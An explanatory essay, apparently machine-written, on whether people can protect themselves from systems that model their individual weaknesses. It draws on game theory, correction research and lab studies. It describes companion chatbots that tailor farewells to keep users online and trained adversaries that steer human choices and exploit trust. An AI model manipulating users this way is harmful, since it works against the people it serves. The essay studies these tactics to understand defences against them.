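# Can people protect their own minds from systems that model their individual weaknesses?

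## What a system can know about a person and where protection could act

A companion chatbot talks with one user over weeks or months, usually in the role of a friend or partner, and keeps a record of what the user tells it. Suppose a user types that she is going to bed. On earlier evenings, according to the record, she stayed when the talk turned to her sister and left when it turned to work. So the chatbot wishes her good night and asks whether her sister ever called back, and she stays another twenty minutes. She may well have enjoyed them, but a prediction about her in particular determined the wording of the reply.

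Shopping sites, video feeds, political advertisers and apps that hand out work do versions of the same thing. Much of the writing on such systems is about what they do to people. A narrower question is whether a person can protect herself by being hard to predict, knowing what is going on, getting help, leaving, or setting limits beforehand.

Some replies that delay a goodbye don't depend on a record of the user. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) opens with a companion that answers a farewell by announcing that it has one more thing to say. That line could be used on anyone, unlike the question about the sister, which fits only one person. In real cases, it is often hard to tell whether a reply depends on a record. A woman interviewed for *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (Chen and Hiniker, 2026) said that her companion app kept records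 and adapted to her, and that its farewell made her doubt her decision to delete it. It is unclear from her account whether the farewell drew on those records.

### What an individual model is

An individual model is a learned or statistical representation that predicts one particular person's choices or reactions. It can be as crude as a table of what she clicked and when. Researchers who build such models from large language models call them digital twins. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) describes the method, which is to take one person's real answers and have the model answer new questions as that person would. It also acknowledges that no set of inputs captures a whole person, so every twin is incomplete, and the aim is only to come close enough to be useful. This incompleteness is limited reassurance, because a model can be wrong about a user's politics and taste in music and still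 be right about what she does at eleven at night when she is bored.

Each kind of data reveals something different about a person. Clicks show what held their attention and for how long. Purchases show what they will pay for, and at what time of the month. A wristband that records heart rate and sleep gives evidence of their current condition, which last year's purchases do not. Chat history differs from these because people supply it in their own words, including their fears and family quarrels. This material is part of the product in a companion system. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) argues that a lasting memory of one specific user is critical for companion systems and optional for systems that work more like a shop assistant.

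These systems usually output a trait (she is anxious by temperament), a momentary state (she is lonely tonight) or a next choice (she will log off within five minutes). A model can predict a choice without identifying a trait or a state. *Personalized Prediction of Perceived Message Effectiveness* (2026) gives a language model a participant's personal details and up to seven messages that the participant has already rated, then instructs it to simulate that participant and rate a new message. *From Survey Histories to Interpretable Digital Twins* (2026) uses a more explicit method. It first identifies which dimensions of behaviour matter for a task, then looks for evidence about the respondent on those dimensions, and then learns when that evidence should shift the prediction and in which direction. For example, evidence of thrift should affect the prediction for a question about prices,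 and perhaps for no other question.

A model can predict people's behavior accurately without capturing anything specific to each person. If nine users in ten come back the next day, a program that predicts a return for everybody is right 90% of the time without using any information about them individually. This is why *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) compares a model's answers with generic expectations about how people score, and warns that a low average error is no evidence of an individual fit. The usual safeguard is to test the model on answers that were held back from it. The dataset behind *From Survey Histories to Interpretable Digital Twins* covers more than two thousand people, with 500 questions per person as input and 88 kept for testing. The same caution applies to resistance, since someone who beats a model of the average human may still fail against a model of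 herself.

### Predicting a person and changing what she does

A prediction can be excellent and give no influence at all. Take two invented users who have just said goodbye. The first will be back tomorrow with probability 0.95, whatever the chatbot replies. The second will be back with probability 0.3 after a plain good night and 0.5 after a reply written with her in mind. The first user is far easier to predict, and the reply makes no difference to her. The second is close to a coin toss, and the reply moves her by 20 percentage points. Anyone who wants to influence users needs this difference:

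effect(x) = P(return | tailored reply, x) − P(return | plain reply, x)

where x stands for everything the system has recorded about the user. Estimating it takes more than a log of past behaviour, since nobody ever observes the same user on the same evening with both replies. The operator has to vary the replies, preferably at random, and compare similar users or similar evenings. So being predictable is not the same as being controllable. The unwelcome converse is that being unpredictable is no guarantee of safety.

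Prediction and influence also run together, because a prediction can help to bring about the thing predicted. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction*, give the example of a video service whose model predicts that a visitor will like a video. The service therefore displays it prominently, and the visitor becomes more likely to watch. Their formal version starts from a model φ that is now in use and a new model θ that might replace it. D(θ) is the pattern of behaviour that follows once θ is running, and Risk is the average size of the prediction error (more generally, of whatever loss the operator wants to keep small). The error of the new model after its release then splits in two:

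Risk(θ, D(θ)) = Risk(θ, D(φ)) + [Risk(θ, D(θ)) − Risk(θ, D(φ))]

The identity only adds and subtracts a term, but its two parts mean different things. The first is the error on people as they behave now, and reducing it is ordinary learning. The bracket is the change in error caused by people behaving differently under the new model. When it is negative, the model has become more accurate because people have moved towards its predictions. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call this second way of reducing error "steering".

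Steering one person means choosing what she sees or receives so that her predicted response is the one the operator wants. How far a firm can do this is a question of cause and effect, which predictive accuracy doesn't measure. *Performative Power* (2022) proposes to measure it directly, as how much participants change in response to a platform's actions, and shows that a firm with little of this power can do no better than learn from the behaviour it already observes.

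### Tailoring, manipulation and vulnerability

Tailoring means fitting a message to what the sender knows about its recipient. In advertising and politics it is usually called microtargeting. A bookshop is tailoring when it writes to a customer about the third volume of a series because she bought the first two. A tailored message is not necessarily more persuasive, and persuasion trials test whether it is. A system can steer people without a tailored message, or any message, for example by choosing the order of videos in a feed. *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) describes a case from paid work, in which Uber's app reminded drivers who were trying to log off how close they were to an earnings goal. Both tailoring and steering can be harmless or even beneficial. A reminder to take a pill, sent at the hour when a particular patient tends to forget,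 is an example of both.

Susser and colleagues define manipulation as intentionally and covertly influencing another person's decision by exploiting a weakness in how she decides. Persuasion gives her reasons to weigh and coercion removes her other options, but both happen in the open. In their example, showing a psychiatrist's advertisement to people who are looking for a doctor informs them, but showing it only to people whom the advertiser suspects of depression, at the hours when they are probably at their lowest, is manipulation.

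Much of what people call manipulation is not hidden. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* lists nagging, guilt trips and the threat to sulk, all of which the target can usually see. Susser and colleagues reply that such cases are mostly failed attempts at concealment. *Interpersonal Manipulation* finds that counterexamples have seriously undermined the view that manipulation is hidden influence, along with the rival view that it bypasses reason. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) accepts covertness as a useful but sometimes misleading proxy for manipulation.

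For the question of self-protection, it is more useful to define manipulation broadly, as influence that works by hiding its aim or by getting around a person's judgement. This definition can include an AI companion that openly pleads with a user to stay. It also allows experiments to test whether awareness defeats manipulation. If manipulation ended by definition as soon as the target noticed it, awareness would always defeat it.

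Manipulation may not require intent. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023) treats intent as one of four axes, alongside incentives, covertness and harm, and notes that a recommender system can have an incentive to make its users more predictable, because predictable users are easier to keep engaged. Research on "dark patterns", interfaces that serve the designer at the user's expense, often leaves out intent, as does the definition that *Playing Games with My Heart* (2026) adopts. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* also reads the European Union's ban on manipulative AI techniques as not requiring intent. This seems right for the user at bedtime, because a chatbot whose training rewards long sessions may learn guilt-inducing goodbyes that no employee wrote, and the pull on her is the same.

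A vulnerability is a lasting trait or passing state that makes a person easier to move against her own considered interests. Fondness for a sister, for example, becomes a vulnerability only when somebody uses it to keep a person up later than she wanted. Susser and colleagues give examples of both a trait and a state. The political consultancy Cambridge Analytica claimed in 2016 to fit advertisements to voters' personality traits, such as openness. In 2017 an Australian newspaper reported on internal Facebook documents about detecting when teenagers felt stressed, defeated or overwhelmed. Facebook said that it had never used this to target advertisements.

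Protecting a trait differs from protecting a passing state. A trait changes slowly, so old data can still be used to exploit it, and deleting an account this year may come too late. But a person can learn about her own trait once and prepare for it. States such as loneliness and fatigue come and go, so exploiting them takes fresh data and good timing. They also tend to weaken the attention she needs to notice what is happening, so the best time to guard against fatigue is probably when she is rested. Inside Privacy's *European Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices* explains that the EU's AI Act bans exploiting vulnerabilities that stem from age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. That list does not include loneliness or fatigue as such.

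### Four points at which protection could act

The earliest point at which protection could act is before contact. The user can switch off the chatbot's memory, never tell it about her sister, or set a timer that closes the app at eleven. Withholding data weakens the system's model of her, while the timer only limits what the system can achieve with that model. Evidence comes from field studies of people who hide their data or commit in advance to limits on their own behavior, and from the record of legal limits. Trials that compare persuasive messages with and without personal information are also relevant, because they show how much persuasive effect is lost without the data.

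While a person is interacting with the system, protection means noticing its influence and resisting it, or behaving in a way the model did not predict. Theoretical work addresses whether anyone can outguess a predictor that adapts, and laboratory experiments have tested this by having people play simple games against prediction programs. But these games measure unpredictability, and someone who is unpredictable in a game can still be easy to persuade. Trials of warnings, training, and software assistants that flag suspicious messages during a conversation come closer to the real situation.

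Afterwards, she can try to correct the judgement she has already formed. *Mental Contamination and the Debiasing Problem* (Wilson, Centerbar and Brekke, 2002) illustrates the difficulty with Ms Green, a law partner who takes an immediate dislike to a young African-American applicant and later wonders whether his race had anything to do with it. She cannot observe how her impression formed. To correct it, she would have to know that something had distorted it, in which direction, and by how much. A user who has decided to keep an app after an emotional farewell faces much the same problem. The relevant research includes theories of correction, experiments that reveal an influence after the fact, and surveys of how susceptible people think they are, because someone who believes she is immune has no reason to correct her judgement.

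The last point where protection could act is when a person leaves the system. In the model in *Performative Power*, competition between two firms can be enough to reduce a firm's power over its users to zero if their services are perfect substitutes. A companion that holds a year of someone's confidences has no perfect substitute, and the memory that makes it good company also makes it hard to leave. The operator can also use a goodbye or a few days of silence to judge exactly when to try to keep the user. Evidence about leaving comes from deployed systems that predict departures and try to delay them, and from users' accounts of trying to go.

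### Two questions

A person may still be able to resist a system that predicts her choices, because a model can forecast her behaviour very well without finding anything that would change it. But one refusal is little evidence that she can protect herself. A system that predicts the refusal can try something else or wait until she is more vulnerable, so she has to resist even the most effective of many attempts.

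The other question is whether knowing about the influence cancels it or gives the influencer something new to use. Susser and colleagues write that once people learn of an influence, they regularly factor it into their decisions. But they also write that telling someone she is a target will not neutralise the effect, because she would need to understand who is behind it, what the strategy is and why. Even then she might get the adjustment wrong. In a 1994 review quoted in Econlib's *Overcoming Bias* (2010), Wilson and Brekke distinguish four outcomes of awareness: the person removes the bias, corrects too little, corrects too much, or makes no adjustment.

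A system that models an individual can also record and predict how she reacts to warnings. If she reliably does the opposite of whatever she takes to be a sales pitch, the operator can move her by pitching the opposite of what it wants. If she trusts people who are candid, the operator can use candour to influence her.

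## What theory says about outguessing a predictor and correcting for influence

### Matching pennies and the price of a coin toss

The standard game theory model of a contest between a person and a predictor is matching pennies. Each player lays down a coin at the same moment. The predictor wins the stake if the coins show the same face, and the person wins it if they differ. So the predictor tries to guess which face the person will choose, and the person tries to make that guess wrong.

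Suppose she tosses a fair coin and plays whatever comes up, and let q be the probability that the predictor guesses heads. The guess is right if guess and toss are both heads, which has probability 0.5q, or both tails, which has probability 0.5(1 − q). Together:

0.5q + 0.5(1 − q) = 0.5

The q drops out, so the predictor is right half the time, whatever information it has about her. The tosses have to be independent of each other as well as balanced. Someone who plays heads, tails, heads, tails shows each face equally often, but a predictor that detects the pattern wins every round.

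If the predictor is right with probability p, the chooser's average result per round is (1 − p) − p = 1 − 2p. If it is right 60% of the time, she loses 0.2 of the stake per round on average, or twenty stakes over a hundred rounds. Flipping a coin would bring her average result to zero, which avoids that loss but also gives up the chance to profit from a bad predictor's mistakes. Laboratory experiments can test how well people choose randomly without a coin.

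Heads and tails are worth the same in this game, but the options in ordinary life seldom are. Suppose leaving is worth 10 to the chatbot user at bedtime and staying is worth 2. If she always leaves, she gets 10. If she tosses a coin, she gets 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 2 = 6 on average, so she loses an average of 4 every evening by being unpredictable. She also has to follow the coin when it comes up "stay". If she leaves on those nights too, the system can predict her perfectly again.

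Giving up 4 makes sense only if a correct prediction harms her a good deal. Suppose she gains u whenever the prediction is wrong. Leaving every night, as the system expects, still yields 10, while flipping the coin yields an average of 6 + u/2. The coin is better only if u is more than 8, the full difference in value between leaving and staying. That may well be true for a poker player deciding whether to bluff, but it usually isn't for someone who wants to go to sleep.

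She can also protect herself from steering with a fixed habit. If she leaves at eleven whatever the chatbot writes, a tailored reply has no effect on her. Obeying a coin flip would work too, since no reply can change how the coin lands, but she would lose 4 by doing so. With the fixed habit she loses nothing, although she becomes predictable. For most everyday purposes, it is better to be predictable but hard to influence. The habit is difficult to keep on an evening when the reply is a good one. Commitment devices, which are arrangements made in advance that restrict or penalise one's own later choices, are meant to help with this.

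### Defying a prediction

The philosopher Michael Scriven argued in *An Essential Unpredictability in Human Behavior* (1965) that a person set on doing the opposite of what is predicted cannot be predicted, even in principle. In one of his examples, an insurance agent turns down a driver with a terrible record. The driver sees what the agent expects, takes more care and proves him wrong. Scriven calls someone a "contrapredictive" if they care more about proving the predictor wrong than about anything else at stake in the choice. Formally, the value of surprising the predictor must exceed the difference in value between the best option and the worst. For the user at bedtime, this gives the same threshold of 8.

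A contrapredictive with n options can choose at random, so that the predictor is right one time in n. If she can work out what the predictor will conclude, she can choose something else, and the predictor is never right. Scriven puts the gain over randomising at u/n, where u is the value of a surprise. The gain is therefore half that value with two options and a tenth of it with ten.

His proof assumes that the predictor reasons correctly from some information about her, and that she has the same information and can work out everything that follows from it before she chooses. If the information implies that she will leave, she works out that the predictor expects this, and she stays. If it implies that she will stay, she leaves. The prediction is false in both cases, so the information cannot support a true prediction of her choice. More data would not help the predictor as long as she has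 it too. Scriven compares the result with Gödel's theorem, by which certain formal systems always contain a formula that they cannot prove, however much anyone strengthens them.

The predictor can't solve this by reversing its prediction, because she can work out the reversed prediction too. Scriven also considers an onlooker who watches both sides and predicts the outcome. She can defy him as well if she knows what he knows, but with n options she can defy at most n − 1 predictors. If her only options are leaving and staying, and two systems make opposite forecasts, one of them will be right.

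In *Scriven on Human Unpredictability* (1966), David Lewis and Jane Richardson replied that the proof rests on a hidden premise. They point out that the predictor's failure is only interesting if the predictor had everything it needed, including enough computing power to finish its calculation. She also needs enough computing power to finish hers, or she never learns which prediction to defy. But the more calculation one side can do, the more the other side needs, because the predictor must work out what she will do after she has worked out its prediction. Scriven assumes that there is some pair of amounts that lets both sides finish. Lewis and Richardson call this the Compatibility Premise and find no reason to accept it.

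Without the premise, the outcome depends on who finishes calculating. If only the predictor finishes, she has no prediction to defy, and the prediction comes true. If the predictor does not finish, it has to guess. Whichever side failed to finish could have done better with more computing power, so neither result shows that human behaviour is unpredictable in principle.

Scriven could respond by letting the chooser delay her choice until she finishes her calculation, however long it takes. Lewis and Richardson answer that the predictor may then take unlimited time too. Unless the Compatibility Premise is true after all, neither the chooser nor the predictor would ever stop calculating, and Lewis and Richardson deny that endless calculation is possible even in principle.

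They concede part of Scriven's conclusion, that for any given predictor there could be some person who escapes it. They deny that any one person could escape every possible predictor. Their reply seems right, but the part they concede is little use to someone who wants to protect herself, because she would have to be the person who can outcompute the particular predictor she faces.

To reconstruct the prediction under Scriven's own conditions, she would need the system's record of her, including the evenings she has forgotten, and whatever it has learned from other users who resemble her. She would also need the model, or a copy that gives the same answers, and she would have to finish her calculation in the few seconds between reading the reply and typing her own. The system finished its calculation before the reply appeared on her screen. Acting after the system would be an advantage if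 she could see its prediction, but it does not help her reconstruct it.

If the system does show its prediction, she needs none of this. Scriven describes an experiment in which one person announces a guess about whether another will turn his head left or right, and the other turns it the opposite way. One success proves little, since a predictor with complete information about him might have announced the other direction. But each guess has one chance in two of matching what such a predictor would have announced. If he defies all ten guesses in ten rounds, the probability that none of them matched is about one in a thousand, which makes this a convincing demonstration that a person can defy a prediction she is told.

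A person who can't see a prediction can only defy what she believes it to be. Suppose she usually leaves at eleven. Assuming the system predicts this, she stays until 11:30 to defy it. But her chat history contains several complaints about being predictable, and she stayed late after each one, so the system had already predicted 11:30. Scriven allows that a predictor can succeed in such cases if she wrongly thinks she knows all its relevant data, the data she has in mind point to a definite prediction, and the data it actually has show how she will respond.

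He expected mistakes like hers to come to light once the predictor acted on its forecasts, as they might in a limited war. He advised a predictor with secret data to save it for an occasion when the gain is very large, because using the data reveals it. A chatbot user has less reason to expect that her mistakes will come to light. Unlike a general, who can see where the enemy has moved his troops, she sees only a friendly message that might look the same whichever hour the system had forecast, so she could be wrong every night for a year without finding out.

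Successfully defying a prediction can still leave a person worse off. If the system did expect her to leave at eleven, staying until half past proves it wrong but lowers her payoff by 8.

### What a person knows about persuasion

Few people try to outguess a system. Most people who suspect that something is influencing them try to correct for it, and two theories from 1994 describe how. One comes from consumer research. In *The Persuasion Knowledge Model*, Friestad and Wright (1994) criticized theories of persuasion for ignoring what its targets know about it. Their model treats a sale as something like a game in which buyer and seller both pursue goals. The buyer has an intuitive theory of what sellers want, which tactics they use and how those tactics work. She uses this persuasion knowledge to refine her opinion of the product and the seller.

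This knowledge works by changing what a tactic means to her. A shop assistant's compliment is pleasant until the customer recognises it as part of the sale, and then she treats it as evidence about the assistant. *Notes on Friestad & Wright (1994)*, a summary of the article, calls this the "change-of-meaning" principle. Nielsen, Bellger and Siems apply the model to "washing", as in greenwashing, where a company advertises virtues it may not have. They warn that once customers suspect washing, the company's message does harm instead of helping.

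The persuasion knowledge model treats people as more capable than a theory of passive audiences would, but it also shows where a system that models individuals has an advantage. *Thirty years of persuasion knowledge research* (Isaac and Calder, 2025) defines persuasion knowledge as a consumer's literacy in common marketing tactics, together with her assumptions about what marketers hope to achieve. People acquire that literacy by meeting the same tactics repeatedly and by hearing about them from others. They can learn to recognize a shopping site's countdown clock this way, but if a companion app keeps a user talking by asking about her sister, nobody else has received that question and could have warned her about it. Her knowledge of the operator's aim is less affected, because she can know that the app earns more when she stays without knowing how it will try to keep her.

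### Correcting a judgement

The psychologists Timothy Wilson and Nancy Brekke studied mental contamination, which Wilson and colleagues define as unconscious or uncontrollable mental processing that produces judgements, emotions or behaviour the person herself does not want. Like Ms Green, she has to notice the influence and know its direction and size to correct for it. She also has to want to remove it and be able to adjust.

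A person can fail by missing any one of these requirements. *Why Antibias Interventions (Need Not) Fail* similarly concludes that people regulate prejudice successfully only if they have the motivation, the awareness and the skill. To illustrate with invented figures, a person with an independent 80% chance of meeting each of the five requirements (noticing, wanting, direction, size and ability) would meet all five about a third of the time.

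Noticing an influence changes little when people don't much want to correct for it. In the experiment reported in *How does explicit reliability guide choices?*, participants made choices with the help of sources whose reliability they knew. Some of the sources were right only 50% of the time, no better than chance. Participants correctly reported that these sources had swayed them, and swayed them more when more of the sources agreed, but they remained biased. The bias did not significantly reduce their accuracy, so they may have had too little reason to make the effort to correct for it. A user who enjoys the twenty extra minutes may also have too little reason.

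How well people can correct for an influence depends partly on what else they are thinking about. *The Influence of Instructions to Correct for Bias on Social Judgments* (Khan, Dang and Mack, 2014) describes an earlier study of the stereotype that men make better leaders. Participants kept busy with another task rated men as more competent leaders than women, while the others rated the two alike, apparently because they had corrected for the stereotype. This supports the suspicion that tired people correct less. Feelings are harder to correct than opinions, since someone can decide to lower her rating of an app by ten points but can't decide in the same way to feel less guilty about deleting it.

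Khan and colleagues conclude that people tend to know the direction of a bias but not always its size. In their experiment, 130 women at an American university read a conversation in which a student called Jim hears about Ann's mediocre grades and asks whether she has thought of getting a tutor. The remark can be read as helpful or condescending. Half the women also read an instruction to look out for anything that might bias their answers and adjust for it, without being told what the bias might be. Among women who did not read the instruction, those with traditional views of gender rated Jim more favourably than those with egalitarian views did, but the order reversed among women who read it. As a group, the women had adjusted in the right direction but too far. When Jim instead told Ann to switch to an easier major, which is plainly rude, they all rated him badly, so bias seems to matter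 most when the evidence is ambiguous.

A correction can also be misplaced. In a study that Khan and colleagues describe, participants rated holiday resorts for either weather or job satisfaction, then rated cities in the American Midwest for weather. When the experimenters told them outright that the first task would affect the second, both groups adjusted their ratings of the cities, even though the job-satisfaction group had not been thinking about weather. After a vaguer warning, only the weather group adjusted. Journals later retracted dozens of other papers by Diederik Stapel, who co-wrote the study, for fabricated data. Khan and colleagues note that this one has not been retracted, but it is weak support on its own.

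Suppose a user would rate an app at 50 out of 100 if nobody had tried to influence her, and the app's emotional farewell adds 8 points. She sees only the total of 58. To correct for the influence, she guesses how many points the farewell added and subtracts that guess from 58.

| Her guess at the influence | Corrected rating | Remaining error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (no correction) | 58 | +8 |
| 4 | 54 | +4 |
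| 8 | 50 | 0 |
| 15 | 43 | −7 |
| 20 | 38 | −12 |
| −4 (wrong direction) | 62 | +12 |

A guess of 4 removes half the influence. A guess of 15 overshoots by 7, but still leaves her slightly closer to 50 than no correction would. Correction makes things worse only if she gets the direction wrong or guesses more than twice the true size, which here means more than 16. So a rough correction is usually better than none, provided the influence exists. If the farewell had no effect on her, any correction adds error.

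How much the error matters depends on the decision. Suppose she keeps any app she rates above 50, and her uninfluenced rating of this one is 45. The farewell raises it to 53, so without a correction she would keep the app. If she subtracts 4 points, she gets 49 and deletes it, as she would have done without the farewell. But if her uninfluenced rating is 55 and the farewell raises it to 63, subtracting 15 points leaves 48, and she deletes an app she had good reason to keep.

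The older literature also describes overcorrection. In a passage quoted by Econlib, Wilson and Brekke write that people who have recently been thinking about kindness tend to rate a stranger as kinder. But when they realise that something arbitrary prompted those thoughts, they often rate the stranger as less kind than they otherwise would. Many priming experiments of this sort have not replicated well, so this is better treated as an illustration than as a measurement. *Reactance to Transgressors* also reports that people often overcorrect, because the size of a bias is hard to estimate.

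Econlib adds that an economist might see a mix of undercorrection and overcorrection as evidence that people are rational. This is presumably because opposite errors can cancel out across a crowd, although they don't for one person.

The operator can judge the size of the influence much better than the user can, because it can vary its farewells at random and compare the results. The closest she can come is to record her own judgement beforehand. If she wrote down at noon that the app was worth 50 to her and rates it 58 at midnight, she can at least tell that something happened in between.

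### When the influencer allows for the correction

A seller who knows how much buyers discount his claims can exaggerate to compensate. Suppose his goods are worth 100 and buyers take 10% off whatever a seller claims. If he says 100, they believe 90. If he says 111, they believe 99.9. For a discount of d, he has to claim 100/(1 − d) for buyers to believe 100.

So far the buyers correctly believe the goods are worth 100. Suppose the seller wants them to believe 110, so he claims 122. Buyers eventually learn that goods advertised at 122 are worth 100, and they raise their discount to 18%. He then raises his claim to 134, and they raise their discount to 26%. Each round adds a tenth to the claim, and nothing in the arithmetic ends the process.

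It may end because buyers stop listening. A claim that they ignore cannot move them, although they also lose any honest information it carried. It can also end because exaggeration is expensive. Suppose the seller gains 1 for every point that buyers believe, and a claim of s costs him (s − 100)²/40 in fines and lost customers. Buyers now subtract a fixed number of points k, so his profit from the claim is:

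(s − k) − (s − 100)²/40

The seller's profit is largest at s = 120, whatever k is. Once buyers have learned to subtract 20, they take 120 to mean 100, and neither side has any reason to change. The seller still pays 10 for an exaggeration that fools nobody. He would lose profit if he alone stopped exaggerating, because buyers would take an honest 100 to mean 80.

In guessing games, the players' attempts to outguess each other can end in randomness. Scriven describes a chooser who favours her better options until the predictor catches on, and who then switches, but the predictor can foresee the switch. He expects both to settle on a mixture of moves, as poker players do when they bluff some of the time. In matching pennies, the mixture is heads or tails with equal probability, and once both players use it, neither gains by thinking further.

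An influencer might also know in advance how people will react and allow for it in a single step. Scriven discusses such a result by the social scientist Herbert Simon, about election forecasts that change the vote. Suppose a candidate would get 52% without a published forecast, but loses 0.2 points for every point by which a forecast exceeds 50%, because some supporters relax. A pollster's forecast f comes true if f = 52 − 0.2(f − 50), which gives about 51.7%. Scriven objects that there may be no such figure if the reaction jumps. If any forecast of victory cuts her vote to 47%, and any forecast of defeat leaves it at 52%, every forecast of the winner will be wrong. He also notes that the pollster succeeds only by knowing two things the voters don't, namely how they would have voted without a forecast and how they respond to one.

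An operator that tests its messages on its users is trying to learn the same two things about them. It can also make a different claim to each user. A seller with a model of each buyer can say 111 to the buyer who takes off 10% and 143 to the one who takes off 30%, and both will believe the value is about 100. If a buyer becomes more suspicious, the seller can detect it from what she buys and adjust his next claim. Her suspicion protects her while the model is out of date, and for longer if she can check the goods or compare what the seller told her with what he told other people.

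### What the models leave out

Matching pennies and Scriven's proof both assume that the value of each option stays fixed, so leaving is worth 10 to the user and staying is worth 2 all evening. But a good reply from the chatbot might change those values. If it asks about her sister, staying may seem worth 11 to her for the next twenty minutes. If she then stays, nobody has outguessed her, because she is choosing what she now prefers. Whether this counts as a loss depends on whether her preference at noon or at midnight is the better guide to her interests, which game theory can't determine.

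Correction theory has a similar gap. The table above starts from the rating of 50 she would have given if nobody had influenced her. This makes sense for a single farewell. After a year of nightly conversations with a companion, there may be no such rating, because the conversations have shaped what she wants from a companion.

Both approaches deal mostly with a single choice or judgement, whereas the operator can try again every night. If a user notices and corrects nine attempts in ten, her chance of catching every one over thirty evenings is about 4%. She could respond by discounting every warm message from the app, but then she would also discount the one that reminds her to take her pills, just as a buyer who takes 10% off every seller's claims also takes it off the claims of honest sellers.

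## Laboratory contests between people and machines that predict them

In matching pennies, tossing a coin holds any predictor to 50% accuracy, but people mostly choose without a coin. Laboratory contests test how well they do this against a program. In some contests, the program only tries to guess a person's next move. In others, it also uses its guesses to steer her, for example towards preferring one of two buttons. *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making* (Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan, 2020) presents a general method for building programs that steer people in this way, and reports tests of it on about 660 people.

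### Practising on an imitation

A program needs hundreds of thousands of attempts to learn what steers people, and real people are too slow for that. Dezfouli and colleagues therefore trained it on simulated people instead. To build the simulation, they took records of people doing a task with nobody trying to steer them, and used these to train a recurrent neural network, which keeps a running memory of earlier events. After each choice, the network takes in what the person did and what she won, updates its memory and gives a probability for each of her possible next choices. Training adjusts the network until its probabilities fit what people did next.

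They then froze the imitation and trained a second network, the adversary, by reinforcement learning, which is trial and error with a score. On each turn the adversary decides what the imitation sees or wins, and it earns points when the imitation behaves as the researchers want. An early move can affect many later choices, so the adversary has to plan for the whole task.

Finally, real people replaced the imitation. In two of the three tasks, the imitation kept running, but only to track each person's choices and give the adversary a summary of that person's history so far.

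### Three games

In the first task, people chose a hundred times between a square on the left of a screen and one on the right. A smiley face meant they had won a cent, and a sad face meant they had won nothing. Before each choice, the adversary set whether each square would pay. Its goal was to make people choose one square, the target, as often as possible.

*From choice architecture to choice engineering* (Dan and Loewenstein, 2019) introduced the task and its main rule, that each square must carry a reward on exactly 25 of the 100 turns. The rule makes the two squares worth the same over the whole session and prevents the adversary from always rewarding the target and never the other square.

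The adversary got around the rule by choosing when to place the rewards. Suppose the imitation predicts a 90% chance that a player will choose the target next. She then has only a 10% chance of finding a reward placed on the other square. If the adversary could place all 25 of that square's rewards at such moments, she would find two or three of them, whereas someone choosing at random would find twelve or thirteen. The other square would seem less rewarding to her, even though it had just as many rewards as the target.

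Dezfouli and colleagues trained the imitation on 484 people and tested the adversary on 157 others. The 157 chose the target 70% of the time, compared with the 50% that equal rewards would suggest. The imitation had chosen it 76.4% of the time, so real people were somewhat harder to steer.

The second task tests self-restraint. People see 350 shapes in quick succession and must press the space bar for a common one, such as an orange circle, but not for a rare one, such as a blue triangle. The adversary could change only the order of the shapes. It put more of the rare ones towards the end, when people make more mistakes, but kept them spread out because a cluster would have alerted people. The 139 people who faced it made 11.7 errors on average, compared with 9.5 when the order was random, an increase of 23% but only about two more errors in 350 trials.

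The third task is a ten-round trust game. In each round, an investor receives 20 units of money and shares as much as she likes with a trustee. The experimenter triples the shared amount, and the trustee decides how much to send back. People played the investor and the adversary played the trustee. One version of the adversary was designed to earn as much as possible. It began with generous repayments, cut them sharply once people had started to trust it, and repaid nothing in the last round. It earned significantly more than a trustee that repaid at random. Another version used the same method for a fairer purpose, to even out the two players' earnings, and it left a smaller gap than random repayment did.

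### How much the adversary knew about each person

Dezfouli and colleagues describe a consent form and the rates of pay, but they don't mention warning participants that a program would try to steer them. So their results are about people who had no particular reason to be on guard.

These experiments are also weak evidence about models of individual people. Everything the adversary had learned about human choice came from other people, and its training ended before the player arrived. In the two-choice task and the trust game, it reacted to what the player had done over the past few minutes. In the self-restraint task, it received no information about the player's responses. CSIRO (2021), the Australian science agency where Dezfouli worked, announced the research as three experiments in which a machine gained insights from participants' responses and targeted their vulnerabilities. That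 description fits the first two tasks only loosely and is wrong about the self-restraint task.

An adversary's success depends on how accurately it models its opponent. Dezfouli and colleagues trained another adversary against Q-learning, a standard algorithm that keeps a running value for each option and raises it after a reward. When they used that adversary against the imitation of people, the imitation chose the target option only 58.1% of the time. A model fitted to one person might conceivably do better than 70%, but they did not test one.

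Steering people to a target 70% of the time does not require a trained model. Dan and Loewenstein had invited researchers to compete at steering people in the two-choice task. Shani-Narkiss, Eitam and Amsalem (2025) wrote the winning entry by hand and describe it in *Using an algorithmic approach to shape human decision-making through attraction to patterns*. At first, every second click on the target earns a reward, then every third, every fourth and finally every fifth. Trying the other square interrupts the pattern, and that square gives rewards only when the target is also about to give one, or near the end. The 262 people who played against this algorithm chose the target 69.8% of the time. Shani-Narkiss and colleagues think people are drawn to regularity, but acknowledge that a wish for control or a dislike of risk might also explain the result.

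The algorithm beat the strongest fixed schedule, which gave rewards in the same order whatever people did, by about 5 percentage points. The fixed schedule therefore achieved roughly three quarters of the shift from 50% to 70%. This suggests that hiding their choices from the system would have given people only limited protection in this task.

### Trying to be unpredictable

People who try to produce a random sequence usually switch too often, because a long run of the same choice doesn't feel random. If someone switches between heads and tails on 60% of rounds, a program that always guesses a switch will be right 60% of the time, with no other information about her. But *Breaking the bonds of reinforcement* reports complaints that the early studies of human randomness used artificial tasks, sometimes nudged people towards particular errors, and gave them neither feedback nor a reason to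 do well.

In *Characterizing human random-sequence generation in competitive and non-competitive environments using Lempel–Ziv complexity*, Wong, Merholz and Maoz (2021) asked students to make 200 random choices of rock, paper or scissors, play 200 rounds against a computer, and then make another 200 random choices. The computer searched each student's earlier moves and results for patterns and used them to try to beat the student. Some students knew this and were told to be as random as possible. Others were told only to try to win. The researchers measured randomness by compressing each sequence, since sequences with repeated patterns compress to a smaller size.

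During the game, the students' choices were statistically indistinguishable from a computer's pseudo-random numbers. Knowing about the predictor made no measurable difference, presumably because the students who didn't know about it learned the same lesson by losing. The improvement disappeared when the game ended.

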